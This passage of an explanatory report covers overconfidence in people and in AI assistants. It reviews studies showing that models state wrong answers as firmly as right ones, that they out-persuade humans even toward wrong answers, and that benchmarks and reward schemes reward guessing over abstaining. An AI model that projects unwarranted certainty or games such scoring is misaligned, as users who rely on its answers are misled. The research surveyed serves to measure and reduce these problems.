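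The advisers in the stock experiments dropped their extra confidence when honesty was in their interest, but the contestants and essay writers did not. This may be because the stock advisers only sent a number, so they had no face or voice to control and gained nothing by believing their own exaggeration. That can't fully explain the difference, because the essay writers were out of sight too. People may also find it easier to deceive themselves about their own intelligence or knowledge than about the price of an unnamed stock. Deliberate exaggeration and self-deception probably both occur, and a listener who hears "90%" can't tell which one produced it.

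### Overconfidence and status

A lasting reputation for ability is worth much more than persuading one employer. Schwardmann and van der Weele describe a series of experiments by Anderson and colleagues (2012) in which overconfident people had higher status in groups. When the researchers prompted people to want status, those people also rated themselves higher on skills that matter in business. Wanting status may therefore cause the overconfidence that helps people gain it.

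Murphy and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. According to Soldà and colleagues, Murphy's team followed 894 high-school boys for two school years, and those who were overconfident about their sporting ability became more popular. Personality could explain part of the link, since a sociable boy may both overrate himself and make friends easily.

In Kennedy and colleagues' work on voice and posture, people who gained status through overconfidence kept it after others discovered the error. If the same happens elsewhere, a group that replaces its leader only when it loses respect for him may keep an overconfident one for a long time. Similarly, where voters favour certainty, a candidate who admits that a policy has drawbacks may lose to one who doesn't, even if both know about them.

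Overclaiming can also keep rivals away. In an experiment by Charness and colleagues, players overstated their ability when this could deter an opponent from entering a contest. But people sometimes prefer to look less confident. Schwardmann and van der Weele mention a study by Thoma in which men lowered their stated confidence when others could see how overconfident they were, apparently to be liked.

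### Can listeners tell who is lying?

People can't reliably protect themselves from deception by recognising liars. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies of 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly judged 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

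These figures show how little a listener learns from her impression. If half of all statements are lies, she will judge 61% of the true ones and 53% of the lies to be honest. The chance that a statement is true, given that it seems honest to her, is then

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.61}{0.5\times 0.61+0.5\times 0.53}\approx 0.54$$

Before she formed an impression it was 50%.

Some people look honest whatever they say, which helps explain why people are poor at detecting lies. In *Sender Demeanor* (2011), Levine, Serota and colleagues selected recordings of speakers who generally seemed more or less honest. In some sets, the honest-looking speakers were telling the truth and the dishonest-looking ones were lying. In others it was the reverse. Judges did well with the first kind of set and badly with the second, and this difference explained as much as 98% of the variation in their accuracy. They responded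 strongly to the speakers' manner, which usually has little to do with whether a statement is true. An ordinary sample includes both speakers whose manner matches their honesty and speakers whose manner doesn't, so the judges' successes and failures largely cancel out and their accuracy is near chance.

Schwardmann and van der Weele cite research linking lying to wider pupils and false smiles, and an experiment by Belot and van de Ven in which buyers who met sellers face to face detected fraud somewhat more often than chance. In a third of their own sessions, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave employers a three-minute lesson on signs of lying, such as fidgeting and fast breathing. These employers no longer seemed swayed by the contestants' confidence. But by bad luck, very few contestants in these sessions had drawn a misleading ball, which made it hard to separate confidence from real performance.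 The result is therefore too uncertain to justify recommending the lesson.

Even a perfect lie detector could show only that a contestant who had convinced himself believed his 80% figure. An employer would still have to find out whether the belief was justified.

### Is overclaiming a kind of deceit?

Three people might each tell a traveller that they are 90% sure the post office is on the left, when directions like theirs are right only 55% of the time:

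| Speaker | What the speaker privately believes | Would a reward for honest confidence change the figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Liar about confidence | There is a 55% chance that it is on the left | Yes, it would fall to 55% |
| Sincerely overconfident speaker | There is a 90% chance that it is on the left | No |
| Speaker indifferent to the truth | Nothing in particular; he wants to seem helpful | Perhaps, if it made him stop and think |

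The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* describes a speaker who doesn't care whether what he says is true or false, whereas a liar keeps track of the truth to hide it. A language model can produce the same sentence as either of them without intending to mislead, because of how developers train it.

One argument for treating every kind of overclaiming as deceit is that the traveller suffers the same harm in all three cases. False beliefs are harmful because people plan their actions around them. Emphasis changes people's beliefs whether or not the evidence supports it, so someone who speaks with more certainty than the evidence allows tends to leave others with worse beliefs, which they may pass on. People can choose to do this less even if their culture tolerates it, as they can with violence. On this view, a speaker should state his confidence as a number where he can, and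 should correct a listener who seems too convinced, even if her belief is convenient for him.

One objection to holding speakers responsible for how confident they sound is that a healthy society has to cope with people who say false things, and training listeners is safer than depending on every speaker's restraint. People trying out new ideas may also need the freedom to be wrong. A scientist who had to get the confidence of every remark right might never mention the strange idea that later proves correct. This is a good argument for letting people speculate among colleagues who know they are speculating. It is much weaker for a financial adviser talking to a client, who can't easily tell a speculation from a finding.

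Another objection is that the meaning of a confident phrase depends on convention. Suppose everyone in an office adds 15 points to their real confidence, and listeners subtract 15. A newcomer who honestly says 70% will leave his colleagues thinking he is only 55% confident, so stating his real confidence would mislead them. But this justifies overstating confidence only if the listeners know the convention. An outsider who takes the office's "90%" literally will overestimate the speaker's confidence by 15 points.

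Hostility to overconfidence can also punish the wrong people, because listeners can see confidence but often can't see whether it is justified. They may attack an expert who is sure for good reasons that she can't quickly explain. Some critics add that most people need more courage to make bold, testable claims, and that someone who never risks being wrong may have nothing interesting to say. A speaker can avoid part of this conflict by separating what he believes from what he recommends. For example, a doctor may be quite sure that a patient should have a scan while thinking there is only a 10% chance of finding anything.

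The argument shows that overclaiming harms listeners, but "deceit" usually implies an intention to mislead. The word fits the advisers who lowered their figures when honesty was rewarded. For the contestants who believed their own inflated estimates, "carelessness" seems the better word, at least if they could have checked. The distinction matters because penalties may deter a liar, but a sincere speaker first needs to discover that he is wrong.

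### Persuasion by language models

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people answered quiz questions while chatting with a partner who argued for a particular answer. The partner was either a person who could earn money by persuading or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. Quiz takers earned more for correct answers. They chose their partner's answer about 68% of the time when the partner was the model, compared with 60% when it was a person. Compared with people who worked alone, quiz takers were about 12 percentage points more accurate when the model argued for right answers and about 15 points less accurate when it argued for wrong ones.

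These conversations differed in many ways at once, so the comparison can't show whether the model did better because it sounded surer, gave more reasons or wrote better. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) came closer to an answer in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. They ran three experiments with nearly 77,000 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. They varied the models' training and instructions, and measured how far participants' opinions moved.

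The most effective instruction, to concentrate on facts and evidence, made models 27% more persuasive than a simple instruction to persuade. Adapting the message to the individual had a much smaller effect than training and instructions did. The researchers checked more than 466,000 factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to give more information.

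The amount of information thus seems to explain much of the persuasion in these political conversations. But a message full of names and figures also sounds surer than a vague one, so confident wording may also have an effect. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to change only words such as "certainly" and "possibly" while keeping the facts the same, then change the number of facts while keeping the wording the same.

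The mock interviews in Munich came close to the first half of that test with human speakers. Contestants could give no reasons, but their confidence still slightly affected the employers' ratings. A persuader who can produce any number of plausible details has less need to sound confident. He is also harder to check, because a listener can discount the word "certainly" at once but has to look up each claim separately.

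## Why assistants sound as sure when wrong as when right

How sure an AI assistant sounds depends on how developers train and test the model behind it. The model's probabilities often help identify doubtful answers, but little of this information reaches the user. An assistant with a uniform tone expresses equal confidence in its right and wrong answers, so its wording doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

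### From probabilities to a sentence

Suppose a user asks when the post office in a small town opened. The model might assign probabilities of 40% to 1911, 30% to 1921, 20% to 1908, and 10% to all other years combined. If the software selects 1911, the assistant writes "The post office opened in 1911." For the capital of France, the same model might give Paris a probability of 99% and write "The capital of France is Paris." The two sentences sound equally sure, although the first is more likely to be wrong than right.

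An assistant guessing when a post office opened could write "probably in 1911", but nothing guarantees that it will. It generates "probably" like any other token, with a probability that depends on how often training has rewarded hedges in similar answers. Once "1911" is in the text, every later token depends on it, so the assistant may add that the post office opened shortly before the First World War, which makes the guess more convincing.

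Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can lose the doubt even earlier. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) estimated such a model's confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in its final answer. These probabilities were far too high because the model had usually settled on an answer during its reasoning. The model was right 63% of the time, and its expected calibration error was 0.36, about the same as if it had claimed 99% confidence in every answer. Small differences in the probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.72, but users would not see those differences.

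Asking a model the same question several times can reveal uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Each date looked like a fact, and only the disagreement between them showed that the model was guessing.

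### What training on text contributes

Developers first train a base model to predict text. For each token in the training text, training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The average penalty is lowest when the probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, so this stage tends to produce good calibration. In OpenAI's multiple-choice tests of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, the base model was well calibrated. It was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, a later stage that makes highly scored outputs more likely.

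Even a well-calibrated base model will make errors if it answers everything. It can learn spelling from patterns in the text, but it can't work out most people's birthdays from anything else there. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares predicting such facts to predicting a pet's birthday from its photograph.

Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate by turning the model into a judge of statements. Suppose half of a set of statements are valid and the rest are random errors, and the model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it more than a certain probability. If m is the share of statements that the model misjudges in this way, its error rate when it generates answers is at least

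$$2m-\frac{V}{E}-\delta$$

Here V is the number of valid responses to a question, E is the number of wrong ones, and δ measures miscalibration, which training on text keeps small. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the model misjudges 15% of statements about birthdays and δ is zero, at least 29% of the answers it generates about birthdays must be wrong.

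For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the researchers also estimate the minimum error rate from the training text. They use a method by Alan Turing that takes the share of observations occurring exactly once as an estimate of how much remains unseen. A celebrity's birthday appears on thousands of pages, but an ordinary person's may appear only once, in an obituary. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

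Some errors have other causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The model processes text as tokens, each of which may contain several letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

These results don't make wrong answers inevitable in a finished assistant. A program with a list of known facts and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and reply "I don't know" to the rest. The results explain why base models make mistakes, but not why assistants state them so firmly, since base models often hedge, as people do in writing.

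### What people's preferences contribute

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by first training it on examples of instructions and good answers. They then ask people to choose between pairs of answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant so that it produces answers the reward model scores highly.

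*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared models at different stages of training. Base models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families used more hedges than intensifiers, as did a GPT-3 model trained only on example instructions. Models trained on people's preferences used more intensifiers than hedges, which suggests that the firm tone came from preference training.

The researchers also measured how nine chat models available in 2023 expressed confidence. They gave each model 284 multiple-choice questions, each with 49 versions of the instructions. With no special instructions, only 5% of answers expressed any confidence or uncertainty. This rose to 16% when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to 65% when they asked the model to express its certainty.

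On average across the instructions, 20% of answers contained intensifiers and 14% contained hedges. Of the answers with intensifiers, 47% were wrong. One model's answer confidently gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, when it is Dodoma. Hedged answers were wrong more often, 68% of the time, so the wording gave some indication of whether an answer was right. If we ignore the many answers that had neither, these averages give an AUC of roughly 0.60 for telling right answers from wrong ones by their wording.

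Zhou and colleagues tested an open-source reward model to find out why preference training discourages hedges. They gave it questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored highest, at 4.03 on average, followed by openings with intensifiers at 0.82 and hedged ones at −1.86.

Reward models commonly use a logistic function to convert a difference in scores into a predicted preference. If this one does, it predicts that people would choose the plain opening over the hedged one

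$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(4.03+1.86)}}\approx 99.7\%$$

of the time. The people whose choices the reward model learned from had a much weaker preference. In the researchers' pairwise comparisons, texts with hedges won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with intensifiers. Preference training may therefore turn a slight dislike of hedges into a strong penalty. But the test used incomplete answers, which the reward model may score oddly. Nor do the comparisons prove that people dislike the hedges themselves, since hedged answers may also have been less informative or more often wrong.

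Getting a model to hedge doesn't ensure that it hedges on the answers most likely to be wrong. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked three models from 2024 the same 7,494 questions in five languages, after showing them examples of both sure and unsure answers. The two Llama models varied their wording, but their answers were about equally accurate whether they sounded weakly, moderately or strongly certain. When they sounded strongly certain, the larger model was wrong 39% of the time and the smaller one 49%. GPT-4o was wrong in 15% of its strongly certain answers, and was slightly more accurate when it sounded sure.

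The language also affected the tone. GPT-4o hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers, and it used strong expressions of certainty in 80% of its Mandarin answers and 42% of its English ones. Its accuracy varied far less, from 76% in Mandarin to 81% in English. The differences in tone match how speakers of these languages usually write, so much of the assistant's tone reflected linguistic habit rather than how likely it was to be right.

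### Tests that count only right answers

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users' requests. Under its grading instructions, an answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6 points out of 10, while an honest "I don't know" might score only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user.

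A simple rule shows how such grading rewards guessing. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer costs a penalty c. If the chance of being right is p, answering scores on average

$$p-(1-p)\,c$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. With no penalty, the threshold is zero because guessing can't lower the score. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Similarly, the human speaker described earlier gains by sounding sure about everything if his errors never count against him.

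The table shows two invented models that know the answers to the same 60 of 100 questions. Each has a 25% chance of guessing correctly on any of the other 40. The first model guesses on all 40, and on average gets 70 of the 100 questions right and 30 wrong. The second abstains on those 40.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Chance of being right needed to answer | Score of the model that guesses | Score of the model that abstains |
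|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | above 50% | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | above 75% | −20 | 60 |
| 9 | above 90% | −200 | 60 |

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later paper by the same team in *Nature*, reports a test of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers asked the questions as written, then again with an instruction to always give a best guess.

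| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini (older) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary question:** right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| **Told to guess:** right | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Wrong | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| No answer | 1.5% | 0.4% |

On the ordinary questions, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini if only right answers count, but it gave almost four times as many wrong ones. Subtracting even a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini first. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini got slightly more right, so it scored lower on the ordinary questions because it abstained, not because it knew less.

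GPT-5-mini also abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. It was correct on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When told to guess, it answered a further 62% of the questions but added only 6 percentage points of right answers, so about nine in ten of those guesses were wrong. In an earlier test that OpenAI published, GPT-5-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and was wrong on 26%, compared with 1% and 75% for o4-mini. Abstention rates differed between the two tests, but the gap between the models was large in both.

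Developers use benchmark scores to choose among training data, designs and finished models, though OpenAI accepts that benchmarks don't directly cause false answers. The usual reinforcement learning for reasoning models has a more direct effect, because it applies the same scoring rule during training. Damani and colleagues explain that an answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, whether the model was confident or guessing, and that abstaining also earns 0. They cite several studies in which this training made models more overconfident.

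This grading explains guessing better than it explains missing hedges. "Probably 1911" could earn the same mark as "1911", so optimizing a model only for marks would not teach it to leave out "probably". Preference training is the more likely cause of the missing hedges. Together, the grading and preference training can produce an assistant that guesses without showing it.

Kalai's team want the main benchmarks to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can adjust how sure it must be before answering. A separate test of honesty would do little good if dozens of others still rewarded guessing. The right penalty depends on the question, since a wrong weight limit for a lift is more dangerous than a wrong expansion of an acronym. Ordinary users rarely say how sure they want an assistant to be, so even a model that followed stated penalties perfectly would have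 to judge for itself how much an error might harm them.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of making a model choose between answering and abstaining, developers can have it state its confidence and reward it for being calibrated. The Brier score, introduced earlier as the squared difference between confidence and outcome, suits this purpose. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average cost is

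$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the stated confidence, and the second is zero only when q equals p. If the true chance is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.40 for claiming 1.0, 0.33 for claiming 0.9 and 0.24 for claiming 0.6. Understatement also raises the penalty, to 0.33 for claiming 0.3.

The Brier score alone would create a bad incentive. A model could give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and pay nothing, which beats an honest attempt that costs 0.24. Damani and colleagues therefore add a point for a right answer:

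$$\text{reward}=a-(q-a)^2$$

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one with full confidence loses 1. With honest confidence the average reward is p², so the model does best when it gives the answer most likely to be right.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that measuring honest confidence with a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, can make a deliberate error score higher than an honest attempt. An answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with 30% confidence, would score 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score 0.

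Damani and colleagues used their reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on the same kind of question and on six other sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

| | Base model | Ordinary reward | Reward with Brier score |
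|---|---|---|---|
| **Training task:** accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| **Unfamiliar tasks:** accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on the training task, with very little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, stated confidence still differed from accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. With an AUC of 0.68, the model would also often assign more confidence to a wrong answer than to a right one.

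Asking for caution was much less effective than training for it. When the researchers told the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on the training task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis.

Training on mathematics had similar benefits and limits. The new reward reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on unfamiliar tasks. A version that first learned from 500 written examples of how to analyse uncertainty had a calibration error of 0.18 on unfamiliar tasks, but its accuracy on them was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training.

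When the researchers sampled several answers to one question, the model's confidence in incompatible answers also sometimes added up to more than 100%, especially on unfamiliar tasks. In the post office example, this would be like giving 1911 a 70% chance in one reply and 1921 a 70% chance in another.

### Training on the reader's reaction

How confident an answer sounds depends on more than a percentage at the end. Some models invent a personal memory to support a wrong answer, such as having seen the film in question at the cinema. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) therefore trained models on how a listener would react to the whole answer.

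Researchers had a model write ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model played the listener and decided whether to accept each one. The researchers replaced the answer itself with a placeholder, so the listener had to judge mainly from the phrasing. They then compared the ten answers to each question in pairs. They ranked right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected highest, followed by right answers that it rejected, and then wrong answers that it accepted. Training made the higher-ranked answer in each pair more likely.

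Five people then judged answers to 100 questions, and the researchers excluded any questions whose answers the judges already knew. The judges accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one, but about as many right answers from each (31 and 30). The trained model hedged more, but it also stated some right answers more firmly. For example, it gave the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor with 100% confidence and the rationale "Duh", which a user might find rude.

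The trained model, Mistral-7B, also declined to answer more often, although none of its training examples showed it abstaining. Its abstention rate rose from under 1% to 25%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that was not used in training, its truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90. Training it only to prefer right answers, without a listener, raised truthfulness less, to 0.39.

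Long texts are harder to calibrate because one paragraph may contain both well-known facts and guesses. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as calibrated if its readers can use it to make calibrated predictions about related questions. For example, if readers of many such texts give each of a set of diagnoses a 60% chance of being right, 60% of those diagnoses should be right.

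Their method has two stages:

1. A model writes many paragraphs in response to the same request. Another model summarises them in one paragraph and uses the frequency of each claim to set its confidence. If nine in ten paragraphs name the same band, the summary might put the chance that it is the right one at 90%. The first model then learns to write such summaries directly.
2. A simulated reader sees a new paragraph and predicts the answer to a related question. Reinforcement learning rewards the writer by the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave the correct answer.

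The logarithm doesn't reward deliberate errors here, because the reward depends on the probability that the reader assigns to the true answer. A writer who misleads the reader lowers that probability and loses reward. Damani and colleagues' reward depends instead on the model's confidence in whichever answer it chose to give.

Band and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 7B. In evaluations by both people and language models, the trained model's texts were significantly better calibrated than those of similar models trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions, and to biographies, which the model had not been trained to write.

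*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the other methods researchers have since tried for separating the confidence from the answer. LoVeC (2025) uses reinforcement learning to attach a confidence score to each statement in a long text. ORCE (2026) trains the answer and the confidence separately and tries to give higher scores to answers that are more likely to be correct, an aim that concerns discrimination more than calibration.

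### How well recent models separate right answers from wrong ones

Recent models differ greatly in how often they abstain. The *Nature* researchers gave SimpleQA to four leading models in February 2026. They also tested a simple safeguard in which a model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. The percentages of wrong answers and abstentions below follow from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty, so they may be off by a point:

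| | Right | Wrong | No answer | With check: right | With check: wrong | With check: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

Without the check, Gemini 3 Pro almost never abstained, even though it was wrong on more than a quarter of the questions. The check removed about two thirds of its errors and only a seventh of its right answers. The check added no new facts, so the model's own outputs must have contained information about which answers were doubtful, even though a single reply didn't show it. Frequent abstention doesn't guarantee that the remaining answers are reliable. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on a third of the questions without being told to, but was right on only about 55% of those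 it answered.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, models abstained more when the instructions penalized errors more heavily. But when the rules were equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had never answered. By the rule above, they were right on less than 75% of the questions they answered when the penalty was 3, and less than 90% when it was 9.

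Some newer models differ just as much. According to the website Live in the Future, the "hallucination rate" on a factual test called AA-Omniscience was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. This seems to be how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it didn't get right, since the site also puts GPT-5.5's accuracy at 57% of all questions. If so, GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 37% of all questions. These second-hand figures are weaker evidence than the SimpleQA results.

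Models can do much better when a prompt asks them to state their confidence as a number. In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues put 100 trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash and had the models state their confidence with each answer. The researchers dropped one question because its official answer was disputed.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 91.9% | 90.9% |
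| Expected calibration error | 0.048 | 0.029 |
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 9 |

In this test, the models' expressed confidence varied a lot. But they made so few errors that one or two more confident mistakes would noticeably change the figures. The questions were also easy for these models, and the test doesn't show how often either model hedges when nobody asks for its confidence.

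Grading errors can distort such results. An automatic comparison at first marked several correct answers as wrong, including "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell". Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand and regraded four answers from DeepSeek Flash and three from Claude Sonnet 5 as correct. Without this check, the models would have seemed overconfident on questions they had answered correctly.

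The stated confidence also depended on how the researchers asked for it. When they asked again about the same answers in different words, or asked for the chance of being wrong, it changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed the 80% mark. An assistant that displayed only answers above that mark would show or hide some of them depending on how its developer had worded the request for confidence.

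Asking several times doesn't catch every error either. The researchers had each model answer every question three more times. DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine errors in all three new answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated two of its eight. Agreement among the new answers, with AUCs of 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.77 for DeepSeek Flash, separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the confidence the models first stated.

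In longer texts, a model can still give high confidence to false claims. DeepSeek Flash wrote 100 short biographical claims about 20 people and gave its confidence in each. Wikipedia supported 83 of the claims, contradicted five, and did not settle the other 12. The model's average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones. The second average is very uncertain because it covers only five claims, but the model gave one of those five a confidence of at least 90%.

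## What users infer from an assistant's tone

A user who reads that a small town's post office opened in 1911 can't see the probabilities behind the answer. She has to judge it by its wording, its length, how quickly it appears and what she already believes about machines.

### How well readers spot wrong answers

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well a language model's explanations convey its internal confidence to readers. They showed each of 301 people in the United States 40 answers from a model, with its explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

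In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default:

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the question set | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| AUC of the model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC of readers' estimates | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Between a right answer and a wrong one, the models assigned the right one a higher probability about 75% of the time. Readers did so about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Readers who thought they knew a subject were hardly better. With GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half of a topic's questions right had an AUC (the same measure, on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the others, which was not a clear difference.

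Readers of the multiple-choice answers also overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers picked roughly equal numbers of questions at each level of model confidence, so doubtful answers were probably more common than in ordinary use. A reader who expected a model to do as well as usual would have been too optimistic about this set. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers had so much trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

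### Wording and length

In the second experiment, another 179 people read altered explanations. The researchers told the models to write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", whatever their internal confidence. They also varied the length. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest replies gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

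Readers believed "sure" answers most, "somewhat sure" answers less, and "not sure" answers least. People evidently understand hedges when an assistant uses them. So the poor results in the first experiment must be at least partly due to the default explanations, which gave readers little sign of doubt.

Readers also gave higher estimates after longer explanations, although the extra text did not help them find the errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers had assigned the confident and doubtful wording without regard to accuracy. A long explanation usually takes a person some effort, but a language model can write a hundred words supporting a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

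An instruction to hedge can make a model invent a bad reason to doubt a correct answer. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They reanalyzed their existing data, keeping only the trials in which the two happened to agree, such as a "not sure" explanation for an answer with a low probability. In these trials, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, than those of people who had read default explanations. But no participant used an assistant whose wording was consistently informative, so the result doesn't show whether users would learn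 to rely on such wording more.

Better estimates did not lead to more accurate answers. People who saw the multiple-choice questions chose their own answer after reading the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. Those who used GPT-3.5 were right 51% of the time, compared with 52% for the model, and those who used PaLM 2 were right 45% of the time, compared with 47%. When participants rejected a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time. The answers they rejected were less accurate than the model's answers overall, but their replacements were even less accurate. Participants were no more accurate in trials where the model's wording matched its internal confidence.

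Suppose a model answers C to a four-option question but says it isn't sure, and C has a 40% chance of being right. The other three options share the remaining 60%, or 20% each on average, so a reader who knows nothing about the subject should still choose C. The most likely of four options always has at least a 25% chance of being right, so a warning that it is doubtful never gives her a reason to prefer a particular alternative. The warning is useful if she can look the answer up, ask someone else or leave the question blank.

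The three models date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones make fewer errors on such questions. Readers who overestimated GPT-3.5 might judge a current assistant about right. The effects of hedges and length depend more on readers than on models, so those effects are more likely to have lasted.

### The same hedge in different languages

Whether a hedge makes a user more careful also depends on the language. Rathi and colleagues recruited three groups of 45 people, who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Each person saw hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, with 30 in English and 30 in their other language. Each question came with only the opening words of an AI's reply, for example "I think it's". Participants then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. They never saw the answer, so they could judge the reply only by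 its wording.

The researchers combined these choices with the error rates of models that had answered multiple-choice questions in the same languages. They estimated the risk of over-reliance on a strongly worded answer as

$$\text{risk}=P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{strong wording})\times P(\text{relied on}\mid\text{strong wording})$$

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded replies that people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
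| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated risk with GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |
| Estimated risk with Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

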